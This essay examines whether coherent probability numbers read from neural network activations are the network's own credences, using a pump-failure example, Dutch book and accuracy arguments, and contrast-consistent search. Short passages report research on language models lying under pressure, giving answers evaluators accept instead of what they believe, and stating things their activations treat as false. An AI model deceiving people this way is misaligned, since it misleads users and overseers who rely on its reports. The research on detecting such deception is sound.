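# Coherent probabilities in neural networks that are not the network's own degrees of belief

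## What is a credence, and which other numbers obey the same rules?

A credence is an agent's own degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A proposition is something that is true or false in each way the world might turn out, such as that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow. Philosophers have used credences since the 1920s, chiefly to describe how a rational person should handle uncertainty. Machine learning researchers now attribute them to neural networks, the systems of adjustable numerical weights behind chatbots and most other current AI. On the usual view, credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. Many numbers that are nobody's degree of belief also obey these axioms, and a network can contain several such numbers for the same event at once.

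In *Precise Credences*, the philosopher Titelbaum gives the example of being more confident than not that he will go in to his office tomorrow, though he would not go so far as to say he believes it. If his credence is 0.6, the proposition is still just that he will go, with no number in it. Titelbaum reports that most theorists take the number to belong to the attitude and not to the proposition. This distinction matters for neural networks because a network might represent the content "three percent of these machines fail each week", and even be nearly certain of it, without having a credence of 0.03 in anything.

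Credences are also mental states that help to cause behaviour, together with how much the agent values the possible outcomes, according to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024). Titelbaum's credence of 0.6, for example, affects whether he packs a lunch. Theories of belief differ on what else a state needs to count as a credence, and whether language models have credences is an open question. Keeling and Street found the idea plausible but the evidence inconclusive. More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that degrees of belief usefully describe the behaviour of highly capable models.

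### The axioms and what they leave open

Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. Let P be a function that assigns a number to every proposition in some collection. P is a probability function if

- P(X) ≥ 0 for every proposition X;
- P(T) = 1 for any proposition T that is certain to be true;
- P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) whenever X and Y cannot both be true.

The axioms imply that P(X) + P(not X) = 1, because exactly one of X and its negation is true. If Titelbaum's credence in going to the office is 0.6, his credence in staying away must be 0.4 to satisfy them. A set of numbers is coherent if a single probability function could assign all of them, so 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent here, but 0.6 and 0.5 are not because they add up to 1.1. The conditional probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is P(X and Y) divided by P(Y), provided P(Y) is greater than zero.

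These rules are norms for credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents them as requirements on how an agent's degrees of belief should fit together, and psychologists have found that people often break them. Someone who gives 0.6 to going and 0.5 to staying has made a mistake, but those numbers are still their credences.

The axioms of probability don't specify what P measures, so any quantity that satisfies them is technically an interpretation of them. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), points out that mass, length and area all qualify once they are rescaled so that the whole counts as 1. If you divide a kilogram of flour among five jars, each jar holds a share of zero or more, the five shares add up to 1, and the share in any two jars together is the sum of their separate shares. These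 shares are coherent, but they aren't anyone's degrees of belief. Truth values also satisfy the axioms, if every true proposition gets 1 and every false one gets 0.

Flour isn't counted as a kind of probability, because it plays none of the roles that probability plays in thought and science, but several other quantities do play such roles. Hájek distinguishes three broad concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident an agent is, and a physical feature of some systems that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. The second is credence. The other two are easily confused with it because they have the same mathematical form and often apply to the same events.

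### One pump, five numbers

Suppose a waterworks runs several hundred pumps, and a language model receives the maintenance file on one of them. Let F be the proposition that this pump fails this week, and A the proposition that its alarm sounds this week. Researchers examine the network and find a number that rises and falls with how likely F is. This number could be at least five different things.

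The number could be the network's credence in F. It would then concern this pump, this week, given everything the network has taken in about it: the age of the bearings, the vibration log, and the hot-oil smell a technician noted on Tuesday.

The number could be a frequency estimate, meaning an estimated share of the cases in a stated collection that have some property. Here it would estimate the share of all pump-weeks in the fleet's records that ended in a failure. Such shares obey the axioms because they come from counting. The weeks with a failure and an alarm, plus the weeks with a failure and no alarm, add up to the weeks with a failure. The estimate's accuracy depends on the records as a whole, and whether one pump fails on Thursday hardly affects it. A frequency also isn't automatically a view about any one member of the collection. Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,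 groups himself with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that his own probability of being under seven feet is one half.

A base rate comes closer to the individual case. It is the frequency of an outcome in a reference class, the group to which one assigns the case, and it leaves out any further facts about the case. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and the doctors turned it into a forecast for her by assigning her to that group. They could have assigned her to a different one, and this is the well-known weakness of base rates. The pump, for example, belongs to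 the classes of pumps of its make, pumps over ten years old and pumps that lift sandy water. Each class has its own failure rate, and the records do not show which one to use. A network that holds one of these base rates has a starting point for a credence in F, but it still has to take the hot oil into account.

Objective chance is the probability that a physical set-up gives an outcome, whatever anyone believes. The pump's chance of failure depends on the state of its metal, including a crack that no inspector has seen. Philosophers disagree about what chances are and where they exist. As Hájek relates, David Lewis held that in a deterministic world no chance lies strictly between 0 and 1, while Barry Loewer argues that such chances can exist there too, because the laws may come with a probability distribution over the initial conditions. So it is unclear whether the pump has a chance of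 failure of, say, 0.2, or whether there is only a hidden fact about whether it will fail. Either way, an engineer can build a physical model of wear that outputs 0.2, and a network can learn to compute the same estimate. The pump's chance of failure is different from anyone's credence that it will fail, though Lewis's Principal Principle closely connects the two through a rule for rational agents.

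Höltgen would object to this contrast. On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation in some chosen way and computes a number from the simplification. Even the 1/20 probability for a face of a fair twenty-sided die depends on ignoring everything about the throw except the die's symmetry. He may well be right. The quantities in the pump example would then be the outputs of different methods using different information, and they could still differ in value, so we would still have to ask which one a network carries.

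The remaining alternative, a simulated credence, has no counterpart in the traditional lists. It is a degree of belief that a system computes for an author or character whose words it is predicting. For the pump, it would be how confident a typical writer on the subject would be that a pump like this one is about to fail. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why a network might compute a simulated credence. People's beliefs shape what they write, so working out what a particular author thinks helps predict the next sentence.

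In a small demonstration, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author: some accept one set of propositions, some accept a different set, and some accept everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author whose type was not marked, and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state partway through an article, identified the author's type 98 percent of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type, it produced that type's propositions 89 percent of the time. Andreas concludes that the beliefs belong to the author being modelled, and that the network as a whole has no settled view of the toy world. His simulated authors' beliefs were all-or-nothing, so a simulated credence is a graded version of what he found. The experiment also provides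 little evidence about chatbots, which developers train further to answer in one fairly steady voice.

All five numbers can satisfy the axioms, though the simulated one does so only if the imagined writer is coherent. For each, the value for F equals the value for F with an alarm plus the value for F without one. P(F | A) means something different for each. In the fleet's records, it is the share of alarm weeks that were also failure weeks. As a credence, it is the network's confidence in a failure, supposing the alarm sounds. The values may still coincide. For example, if the file on the pump gives only its make, a sensible credence in F will be close to the failure rate for that make.

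### From text to activations

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. As Keeling and Street describe, the model replaces each token with an identification number and then with an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the token in a high-dimensional space, near others that occur in similar contexts. The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block revises every token's list using other tokens in the text, so "fail" ends up with different numbers after "the pump may" than after "students who". The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

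From the output of the last block the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The standard way to do this is to raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divide by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This next-token distribution is coherent whatever the logits are, because softmax always gives positive numbers that sum to 1. To generate text, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats the process.

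To train the model, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights a little at a time so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. For a chatbot, they then train the model on sample conversations and later on human rankings of its answers, a stage that *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) calls posttraining. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the training objective that such a system only predicts tokens, but its output numbers appear to be about tokens. If a prompt asks whether the pump will fail this week, true or false, and the token "True" receives 0.75, some researchers read that as a credence of 0.75 in F. That reading needs an argument for treating a word's probability as a degree of belief in a proposition, and Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's view that nobody has a satisfactory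 one.

Asking a model how confident it is may not reveal its credence, because a system's statements may differ from what it takes to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) separates truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes to be true. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a few instrument readings, and the developers cannot check its answers about sunshine because nobody measured it. A system that reports its own best guess and a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept behave alike wherever the evaluator is right. The paper proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee the honest system, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put models under pressure to lie, asked them about the same propositions without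 the pressure, and found that many leading models of the time contradicted themselves, though the unpressured answers are statements too and may also differ from what the models took to be true. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which a model's activations encoded the correct answer while the model generated a wrong one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) investigates whether a model playing a persona asserts things that it does not internally treat as true. If the network's own credence exists anywhere, the activations seem a better place to look for it than the transcript.

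The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to read a property from the network's activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To make a truth probe, researchers feed the network many statements they know to be true or false, record the activations and adjust the probe's weights until its outputs are high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Then they test it on new statements, such as F. Contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method, uses no truth labels and instead trains the probe to give a statement and its negation values that sum to one.

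A successful probe shows that the information is in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner treat use as a separate condition, which researchers can test by interfering with the activations. For example, a probe can read off whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. When researchers erase that information, the model gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are", which is good evidence that it was relying on the information. The same test could show that a network relies on its number for F, but that number might still be a failure rate rather than a credence, since a failure rate is very useful for predicting the text of maintenance reports.

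## Why does obeying the probability axioms not make a number a credence?

Suppose researchers find that the network's number for F is coherent, meaning that it fits with the network's values for whatever combination of failures and alarms they ask about, as the axioms require. This would not show that the number is a credence. Philosophers have argued for a century that credences ought to be coherent, most famously with the Dutch book argument, which concerns bets, and the accuracy argument, which concerns closeness to the truth. Both arguments rest on sound theorems, but they assume that the numbers are already somebody's credences and conclude that those numbers should obey the axioms. They give no reason to think that obeying the axioms makes a number a credence.

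### A guaranteed loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, although each bet is acceptable at the bettor's own probabilities. Let F be the claim that the pump fails this week, and suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in F and 0.5 in not-F. On the usual assumption, the agent regards 70 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a bet that returns $1 if F is true and nothing otherwise, and 50 cents as a fair price for a similar bet on not-F. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for $1.20. Exactly one of them returns $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not the pump fails. If the two credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the bets instead. For example, he buys both bets for 80 cents from an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.2, and collects $1.

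A betting quotient is the price of a bet divided by its stake. According to the Dutch book theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if any betting quotients violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. The proof takes the axioms one at a time. An agent with a negative quotient for a proposition will pay someone to accept a bet on it, and so loses whether the proposition is true or false. An agent with a quotient of 0.9 for a certainty will accept 90 cents for a bet that is sure to pay the buyer $1. If X and Y cannot both be true, and the quotient for "X or Y" is lower than the sum of the quotients for X and Y, a bookmaker can sell the agent separate bets on X and Y and buy a bet on "X or Y" from the agent. The payoffs always cancel out, and the bookmaker keeps the difference in price.

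In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that if betting quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Without this result, the threat of a Dutch book would be a poor reason to be coherent, since coherent agents might face the same threat. The result has limits. For example, it covers only a finite number of bets, and an agent who gives 0.9 to something they know to be true can still face a loss that is certain in one sense.

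The converse starts from coherent numbers, but it shows only that no bookmaker can exploit them, not that they are anyone's degrees of belief. To connect the numbers to credences, the argument has to assume that an agent's degrees of belief match the bets the agent finds acceptable, which is disputable even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent can refuse to bet. Or suppose someone has to post odds on a complicated formula that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. They may do better to post 1 or 0 and hope to be right, even if a middling confidence fits their evidence better, because any number in between exposes them to a sure loss.

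Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that these arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and preferences are not clearly a matter of what an agent has reason to believe. The connection is even harder to make for a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that one can offer a model bets or promise to pay it for good forecasts, but it cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

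### Closer to the truth whatever happens

The accuracy argument does without the bookmaker. Give F the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and penalize each number by the square of its distance from the truth value. The incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5 then does worse than the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 in either case:

| Numbers for F and not-F | Penalty if F is true | Penalty if F is false |
|---|---|---|
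| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The saving is 0.02 in both columns for a geometric reason. If we plot each pair as a point, with the number for F on the horizontal axis and the number for not-F on the vertical axis, the coherent pairs form the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose endpoints are the two possible truths. The nearest point on the line to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), and the path between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either endpoint therefore exceeds that from (0.6, 0.4) by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. In general, if the original numbers are p for F and q for not-F, the better number for F is [p + (1 − q)]/2.

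One list of numbers accuracy-dominates another when it is closer to the truth however the facts turn out. De Finetti proved that, under squared error, every incoherent list has a coherent list that dominates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a stronger modern version: under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, every incoherent list has a coherent list that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent list. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected scores calculated from any coherent list are best for that list itself.

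The choice of rule matters. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, 0.7 and 0.5 tie with 0.6 and 0.4, and both pairs get a total penalty of 0.8 if F is true and 1.2 if it is false. But there is a good reason not to use plain distance. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, considers someone who thinks a die is fair and so has a credence of 5/6 that any given face will not come up. By the plain-distance rule, this person should expect a lower penalty from being certain of each face that it will not come up, even though one of them must.

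### Where the credences come in

*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) describes the game that de Finetti and Leonard Savage used to set up their version of the accuracy result. A miser who wants only money receives a dollar for writing down one number for each proposition on a list. Once the facts are known, the miser repays a part of the dollar that grows with the squared distance between the numbers and the truth values. By de Finetti's result, a miser who writes down incoherent numbers needlessly loses money.

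Joyce then asks why the numbers on the list should have anything to do with the miser's degrees of belief. De Finetti often treated this question as empty, because he defined a degree of belief as the number a person would report in such a game. Joyce compares this to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure. We couldn't know in advance that the readings track anything of interest, or that different thermometers would agree. He writes that "it takes an argument" to connect the reports with beliefs.

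The argument he has in mind is short. Let b be the miser's credence in F and p the number reported for F. The penalty is (1 − p)² if F is true and p² if it is false, so the miser expects to pay

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the expected penalty is smallest when p = b, and the miser does best by reporting the credence itself. But this derivation assumes that the miser has a credence b, wants to keep the dollar and picks whatever report minimizes the expected penalty. If any of these assumptions fails, the reported number may not be the miser's credence. For example, a clerk who copies last year's failure rate onto the form also hands in coherent numbers, but they need not be the clerk's own credences.

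Joyce's own argument replaces the love of money with a norm of rationality, that an agent should aim for degrees of belief that are as accurate as possible. This argument is more directly about belief, but it still assumes that the agent has beliefs. In *Accuracy and Coherence* he holds that a rational person's credence in a proposition is their best estimate of its truth value, whether or not their credences are coherent. On this view, a number is a credence because the agent uses it to estimate a truth value, and coherence is a further standard that the agent's estimates may or may not meet.

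The theorems hold for any list of numbers, whatever produced them, including the weights of flour in a row of jars. If a jar labelled "fails" holds 600 grams and one labelled "keeps running" holds 400 grams, their weights in kilograms are closer to the truth about the pump than 0.7 and 0.5, whether the pump fails or keeps running. A bookmaker who treated the weights as betting prices could not find a Dutch book in them.

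Even if credences ought to be coherent, it doesn't follow that these coherent numbers are credences, because numbers that aren't credences can be coherent too. Similarly, tenants ought to pay their rent on the first of the month, but a payment made on the first may be for a gym membership.

Researchers may still reasonably use coherence to decide where to look for a model's credences. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose finding a language model's "beliefs" by searching its internal state for functions that obey the laws of probability. They put "beliefs" in quotation marks themselves, and caution that low incoherence is a reason why we "might say" that a model has beliefs. Their formal definition of coherence applies to any list of events and numbers, although they call the numbers credences from the outset. In their example, several probes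 all put a coin flip at 50 percent, which they call a coherent belief. The probes may have found a belief, but they may instead have found the coin's chance of landing heads or the share of past flips that did, which are also 50 percent.

Herrmann and Levinstein recount how representation theorems in decision theory let one reconstruct an agent's degrees of belief and desires from its preferences, if those preferences meet certain conditions. The evidence is the agent's pattern of choices, and the probabilities count as credences because they help explain it. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought language models' behaviour was too limited for this method to work. Smolin and Wilder's later results on highly capable models suggest that behaviour may now be more informative, but a coherent number found in the activations is not, on its own, a preference.

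### Four sets of numbers for one pump

Coherence does little to narrow down what a number represents, as the following example shows. A pump is in poor condition, F is a failure this week, and A is an alarm. Exactly one of four things will happen: a failure with an alarm, a failure without one, an alarm without a failure, or neither. Here are invented values for the network's own credence and three rival quantities. The base rate comes from a class of pumps in similarly poor condition.

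| | F and A | F, not A | A, not F | Neither | F | A | F given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own credence | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Base rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Objective chance | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Typical author's credence | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

In every row the four cells are positive and add up to 1. This is enough for coherence, because the value of any proposition built from F and A is the sum of the cells where it is true. The value for F is the sum of the first two cells, and the value for "F or A" is the sum of the first three, which gives 0.90, 0.75, 0.92 and 0.95 down the table. We can check these by adding the values for F and A and subtracting the value for both together: 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.40 is 0.90 for the network's own credence, and 0.85 + 0.65 −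 0.55 is 0.95 for the author's.

The rows differ considerably, with fair prices for a $1 bet on F ranging from 50 to 85 cents. But no bookmaker can build a Dutch book from any single row, and no row accuracy-dominates another. If the pump fails after an alarm, the author's numbers have the smallest squared error over the four cells, 0.305 against 0.50 for the network's own credence. If the week passes quietly, the base rates do best, with 0.75 against 1.10. Which row is most accurate depends on what happens to the pump, and being the most accurate would not show whose opinion the numbers were in either case.

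A probe's numbers can be incoherent because it measures different quantities for different sentences. With the values in the table, a probe that picks up the typical author's credence for "the pump will fail" but the base rate for "the pump will not fail" would output 0.85 and 0.50, which add up to 1.35. Each number belongs to a coherent set, and the network's own credence, if it has one, may also be coherent.

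### Making more coherent functions

Coherent functions are also easy to make from other coherent functions. Two operations, both common in statistics, are enough to produce an unlimited number of them.

The first operation is conditioning. Let P be a coherent function, let E be a proposition with P(E) greater than zero, and define Q(X) as P(X and E) divided by P(E). Then Q is coherent too:

- Q(X) is never negative, because it is a non-negative number divided by a positive one.
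- If T is certain, "T and E" is true exactly when E is, so Q(T) = P(E)/P(E) = 1.
- If X and Y cannot both be true, neither can "X and E" and "Y and E". By the additivity of P, P((X or Y) and E) = P(X and E) + P(Y and E). Dividing by P(E) gives Q(X or Y) = Q(X) + Q(Y).

The other operation is weighted averaging. Let P and Q be any two coherent functions, choose a weight w between 0 and 1, and let R(X) = wP(X) + (1 − w)Q(X):

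- R(X) is never negative, because neither part of the sum is.
- R(T) = w + (1 − w) = 1 for any certainty T.
- If X and Y cannot both be true, R(X or Y) = w[P(X) + P(Y)] + (1 − w)[Q(X) + Q(Y)]. Collecting the terms for X and the terms for Y gives R(X) + R(Y).

From the table, the network's own credence in F is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, conditional on an alarm, and 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, conditional on no alarm. We can average these two conditional functions with any weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.6 on the alarm gives back the original function, with F at 0.70. Each of the infinitely many other weights gives a different coherent function that need not be anyone's credence. The same procedure works for any coherent function that is uncertain about at least one proposition.

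Averages of different coherent probability assignments are also coherent. Averaging the network's own credences equally with the typical author's gives cells of 0.475, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.075, with F at 0.775. A probe that produced these numbers would pass every test of the axioms, although neither the network nor the author would hold them as credences.

Joyce states in *Accuracy and Coherence* that a set of numbers is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of consistent assignments of truth and falsehood. The simplest case puts all the weight on one assignment, so that each sentence gets 1 if it is true in a possible world w and 0 if it isn't. Any possible world will do, such as one in which the pump runs without a fault until 2050. Herrmann and Levinstein use "true at world w" as one of their examples to argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify belief. A network might track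 such a property while it processes fiction, and the resulting numbers would be coherent even if the network represented the whole story as false.

Their other examples are "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable". A probe could plausibly pick up either, but they are less secure as examples of coherence. Suppose a third of the population believes that the pump will fail (F) and the alarm will sound (A), a third that the pump will fail without an alarm, and a third that the alarm will sound without a failure. Most people then believe F and most believe A, but only a third believe both. If we give 1 to what most people believe and 0 to everything else, F and A each get 1 while "F and A" gets 0, which breaks the axioms.

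"True and easily verifiable" stops being coherent sooner. If nobody can easily check whether the pump will fail, F and not-F both get 0, when their values should sum to 1. Both properties can still look coherent on some test sentences, for example if these are plain facts that anyone can look up and most people believe, and each is tested only against its negation.

Unlike the majority view, the share of people who believe each proposition is coherent. In the example, the shares are 2/3 for F, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for both, and everyone believes that at least one of the two will happen. These numbers must be coherent (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), because they are an average of three consistent sets of opinions. A test that covered "and" and "or" as well as "not" would therefore rule out the majority view but not the shares. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that many structures other than belief would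 approximately satisfy even such a test.

### Does coherence over time help?

Credences should also change in a particular way. Under the usual norm, conditionalization, an agent that learns E and nothing else should adopt its old conditional credence P(X | E) as its new credence in X. One might hope that this norm would distinguish credences from other numbers that obey the probability axioms, because learning seems more characteristic of a believer than having numbers that add up to 1.

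David Lewis gave a Dutch book argument for this norm too. Suppose an agent has the network's own credences from the table, 0.60 that the alarm sounds and 2/3 in F given an alarm, but plans to have a credence of only 1/2 in F if the alarm sounds. A bookmaker sells the agent a bet for $4 that returns $6 if the pump fails, with a full refund if no alarm sounds. He also sells the agent a bet for 60 cents that returns $1 if the alarm sounds. Both prices are fair at the agent's present credences.

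If there is no alarm, he refunds the $4 and the agent is down 60 cents. If the alarm sounds, he offers $3 to buy back the bet on failure before anyone knows whether the pump will fail. The agent's probability for failure is now 1/2, so the agent considers this fair. The agent has lost $1 on that bet and gained 40 cents on the other, which is again a loss of 60 cents. Talbott (2008) works through a similar case in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, with three wagers and a sure loss of two cents.

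Dmitri Gallow points out, in the abstract of a 2019 paper listed on PhilArchive, that the theorems behind this guarantee need substantial assumptions about the evidence an agent could receive. Even if those assumptions hold, the argument, like the earlier one, is about how someone who has credences should plan to revise them. Quantities that aren't credences can change in the same pattern.

Lewis held that objective chances change by conditionalization, so the chances at a later time are the earlier chances conditional on everything that has happened in between. Before two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of two heads is 1/4. After the first toss comes up heads, it is 1/2, which is 1/4 divided by the 1/2 chance of heads on the first toss. In the table's row for chance, F is 0.60 with or without the alarm, so conditioning on the alarm does not change it. A researcher who saw the number stay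 at 0.60 might suspect that the system was ignoring the evidence, but conditionalization requires the number to stay the same in this case.

Rational credences may also match chances. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) also presents a Dutch book argument for Lewis's Principal Principle, on which an agent should defer to the chances when setting credences. An agent who does this and knows the chance of failure will have a credence in failure equal to that chance. Joyce notes that credence and chance can differ when the agent has what Lewis called inadmissible information, such as news of the chancy process's outcome.

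For frequencies, moving to a narrower reference class is conditioning. Suppose the records cover 1,000 pump-weeks, 100 of which ended in a failure. The alarm sounded in 200 weeks, and 60 of those ended in a failure. It stayed silent in the other 800, and 40 of those ended in a failure. The failure rate is therefore 0.10 overall, 0.30 with an alarm and 0.05 without. Weighted by size, the rates for the two subclasses average to the overall rate: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A lookup table that returns 0.10 for a pump, and then 0.30 once the file includes an alarm, has updated exactly as a conditionalizing agent with those credences would, but by looking in a different row.

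A simulated credence can also follow the rule of conditioning if the network predicts an author who reasons well. When the maintenance report mentions an alarm, such an author should update their confidence by conditioning on it, and a good prediction of what the author writes next has to reflect that update.

Testing over time can detect some blends that testing at a single moment misses, because a blend with fixed weights can violate conditionalization even when its parts obey it. The equal blend of the network's own credence and the typical author's is coherent at any one time, and it gives F conditional on A a value of 0.475/0.625, or 0.76. If the alarm sounds, each part updates properly, and the network keeps blending them equally, the new value for F is the average of 0.667 and 0.846, or about 0.756. To conditionalize correctly, the blend would have had to shift some weight toward the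 author, who had considered the alarm slightly more likely. This discrepancy is so small that a noisy probe would hardly reveal it. The test also would not distinguish a credence from an unblended frequency, chance or simulated credence.

### How much coherence is worth as evidence

It would be too strong to conclude that coherence is no evidence at all. Most numbers one could compute from a network's activations are not coherent, so finding one that is tells us something. Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much. For any particular rival,

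odds of credence to rival after the test = odds before × P(coherent | credence) / P(coherent | rival).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a credence and the alternative are equally likely to pass a coherence test, the ratio is 1 and passing does not change the odds.

Suppose that before testing a probe, we give a probability of 0.2 to its having found the network's own credence, 0.4 to its having found one of the coherent rivals, and 0.4 to its having found something irrelevant, such as how formal the sentence is. Say that credences and rivals each have a 90 percent chance of passing the test, and irrelevant features have a 5 percent chance. If the probe passes, the probability that it found the credence rises from 0.2 to about 0.32, the probability that it found a rival rises from 0.4 to about 0.64, and the probability that it found an irrelevant feature falls to less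 than 0.04.

The researchers have learned a lot, but only by ruling out irrelevant features. The rival explanations together are still twice as likely as the hypothesis that the number is a credence, so more tests of the same kind could raise the probability of that hypothesis to almost one third at most.

These figures depend on which tests the researchers choose. If they check only that the values for F and not-F add up to 1, majority opinion may pass as easily as a credence. If they also test combinations with "and", majority opinion may fail, and passing then favours credence over majority opinion. Coherence is evidence for a credence only to the extent that the rivals being considered tend to lack it.

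The ratio can also fall below 1. Real credences are often somewhat incoherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect a language model's belief-like states to be perfectly coherent either. Shares calculated by counting a single set of records are exactly coherent. Suppose the test requires very precise agreement, and that credences pass it 60 percent of the time and the rivals 95 percent. With the same starting probabilities, a pass still raises the probability of a credence slightly, from 0.20 to 0.23, because it rules out irrelevant features. But the rivals go from twice as likely as a credence to about three times as likely.

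## What have coherence tests found in real networks?

Researchers have tested language models for coherence by searching their activations and by scoring the probabilities they state. The searches tend to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which isn't necessarily truth, let alone the network's own credence. The stated probabilities are often incoherent, and the degree of incoherence depends heavily on how the researcher asks for them. Some of the numbers that score best on these tests are simple counts.

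### A search that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a language model represents as true even when it writes something false. They wanted to avoid human labels, which may be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values. They expected networks to represent truth because it is useful for many tasks, and few other features to be consistent in the same way.

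The researchers write out each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. A linear probe then converts what is left into a number between 0 and 1 for each version, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

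[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first square is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. If it were the whole loss, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. The second square, the confidence loss, prevents this because it is zero only when one of the two numbers is 0. The formula doesn't use the correct answers. It also doesn't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better result.

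Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe with access to the labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. These results are good evidence that activations can contain a correct answer that the model's output doesn't reflect, but they are not evidence about what p⁺ and p⁻ measure.

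Suppose that a CCS probe could pick up any of the four numbers for the pump from the earlier table. Each would get the following loss:

| Number for the pump | F | not-F | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical author's credence | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Own credence | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Objective chance | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

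The consistency loss is the same for all of these credences. The author's credence has the lowest total loss only because it is the most extreme. If the network's own credence were 0.95, it would have the lowest total loss for the same reason.

The confidence loss also distorts the probe's outputs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead, whatever the network's actual degree of confidence. So even a CCS probe that found the network's own opinion would at best show which answer the network favored, not its degree of confidence.

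### Are there few features like truth?

CCS can find what a network takes to be true only if the network represents truth, a simple probe can read that representation, few other features are equally consistent, and researchers can pick the right one from those few. Collin Burns defended the last two points in a December 2022 essay. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) summarize the argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, some other features may well pass the consistency test, but so few that researchers could list them all and identify the network's knowledge among them.

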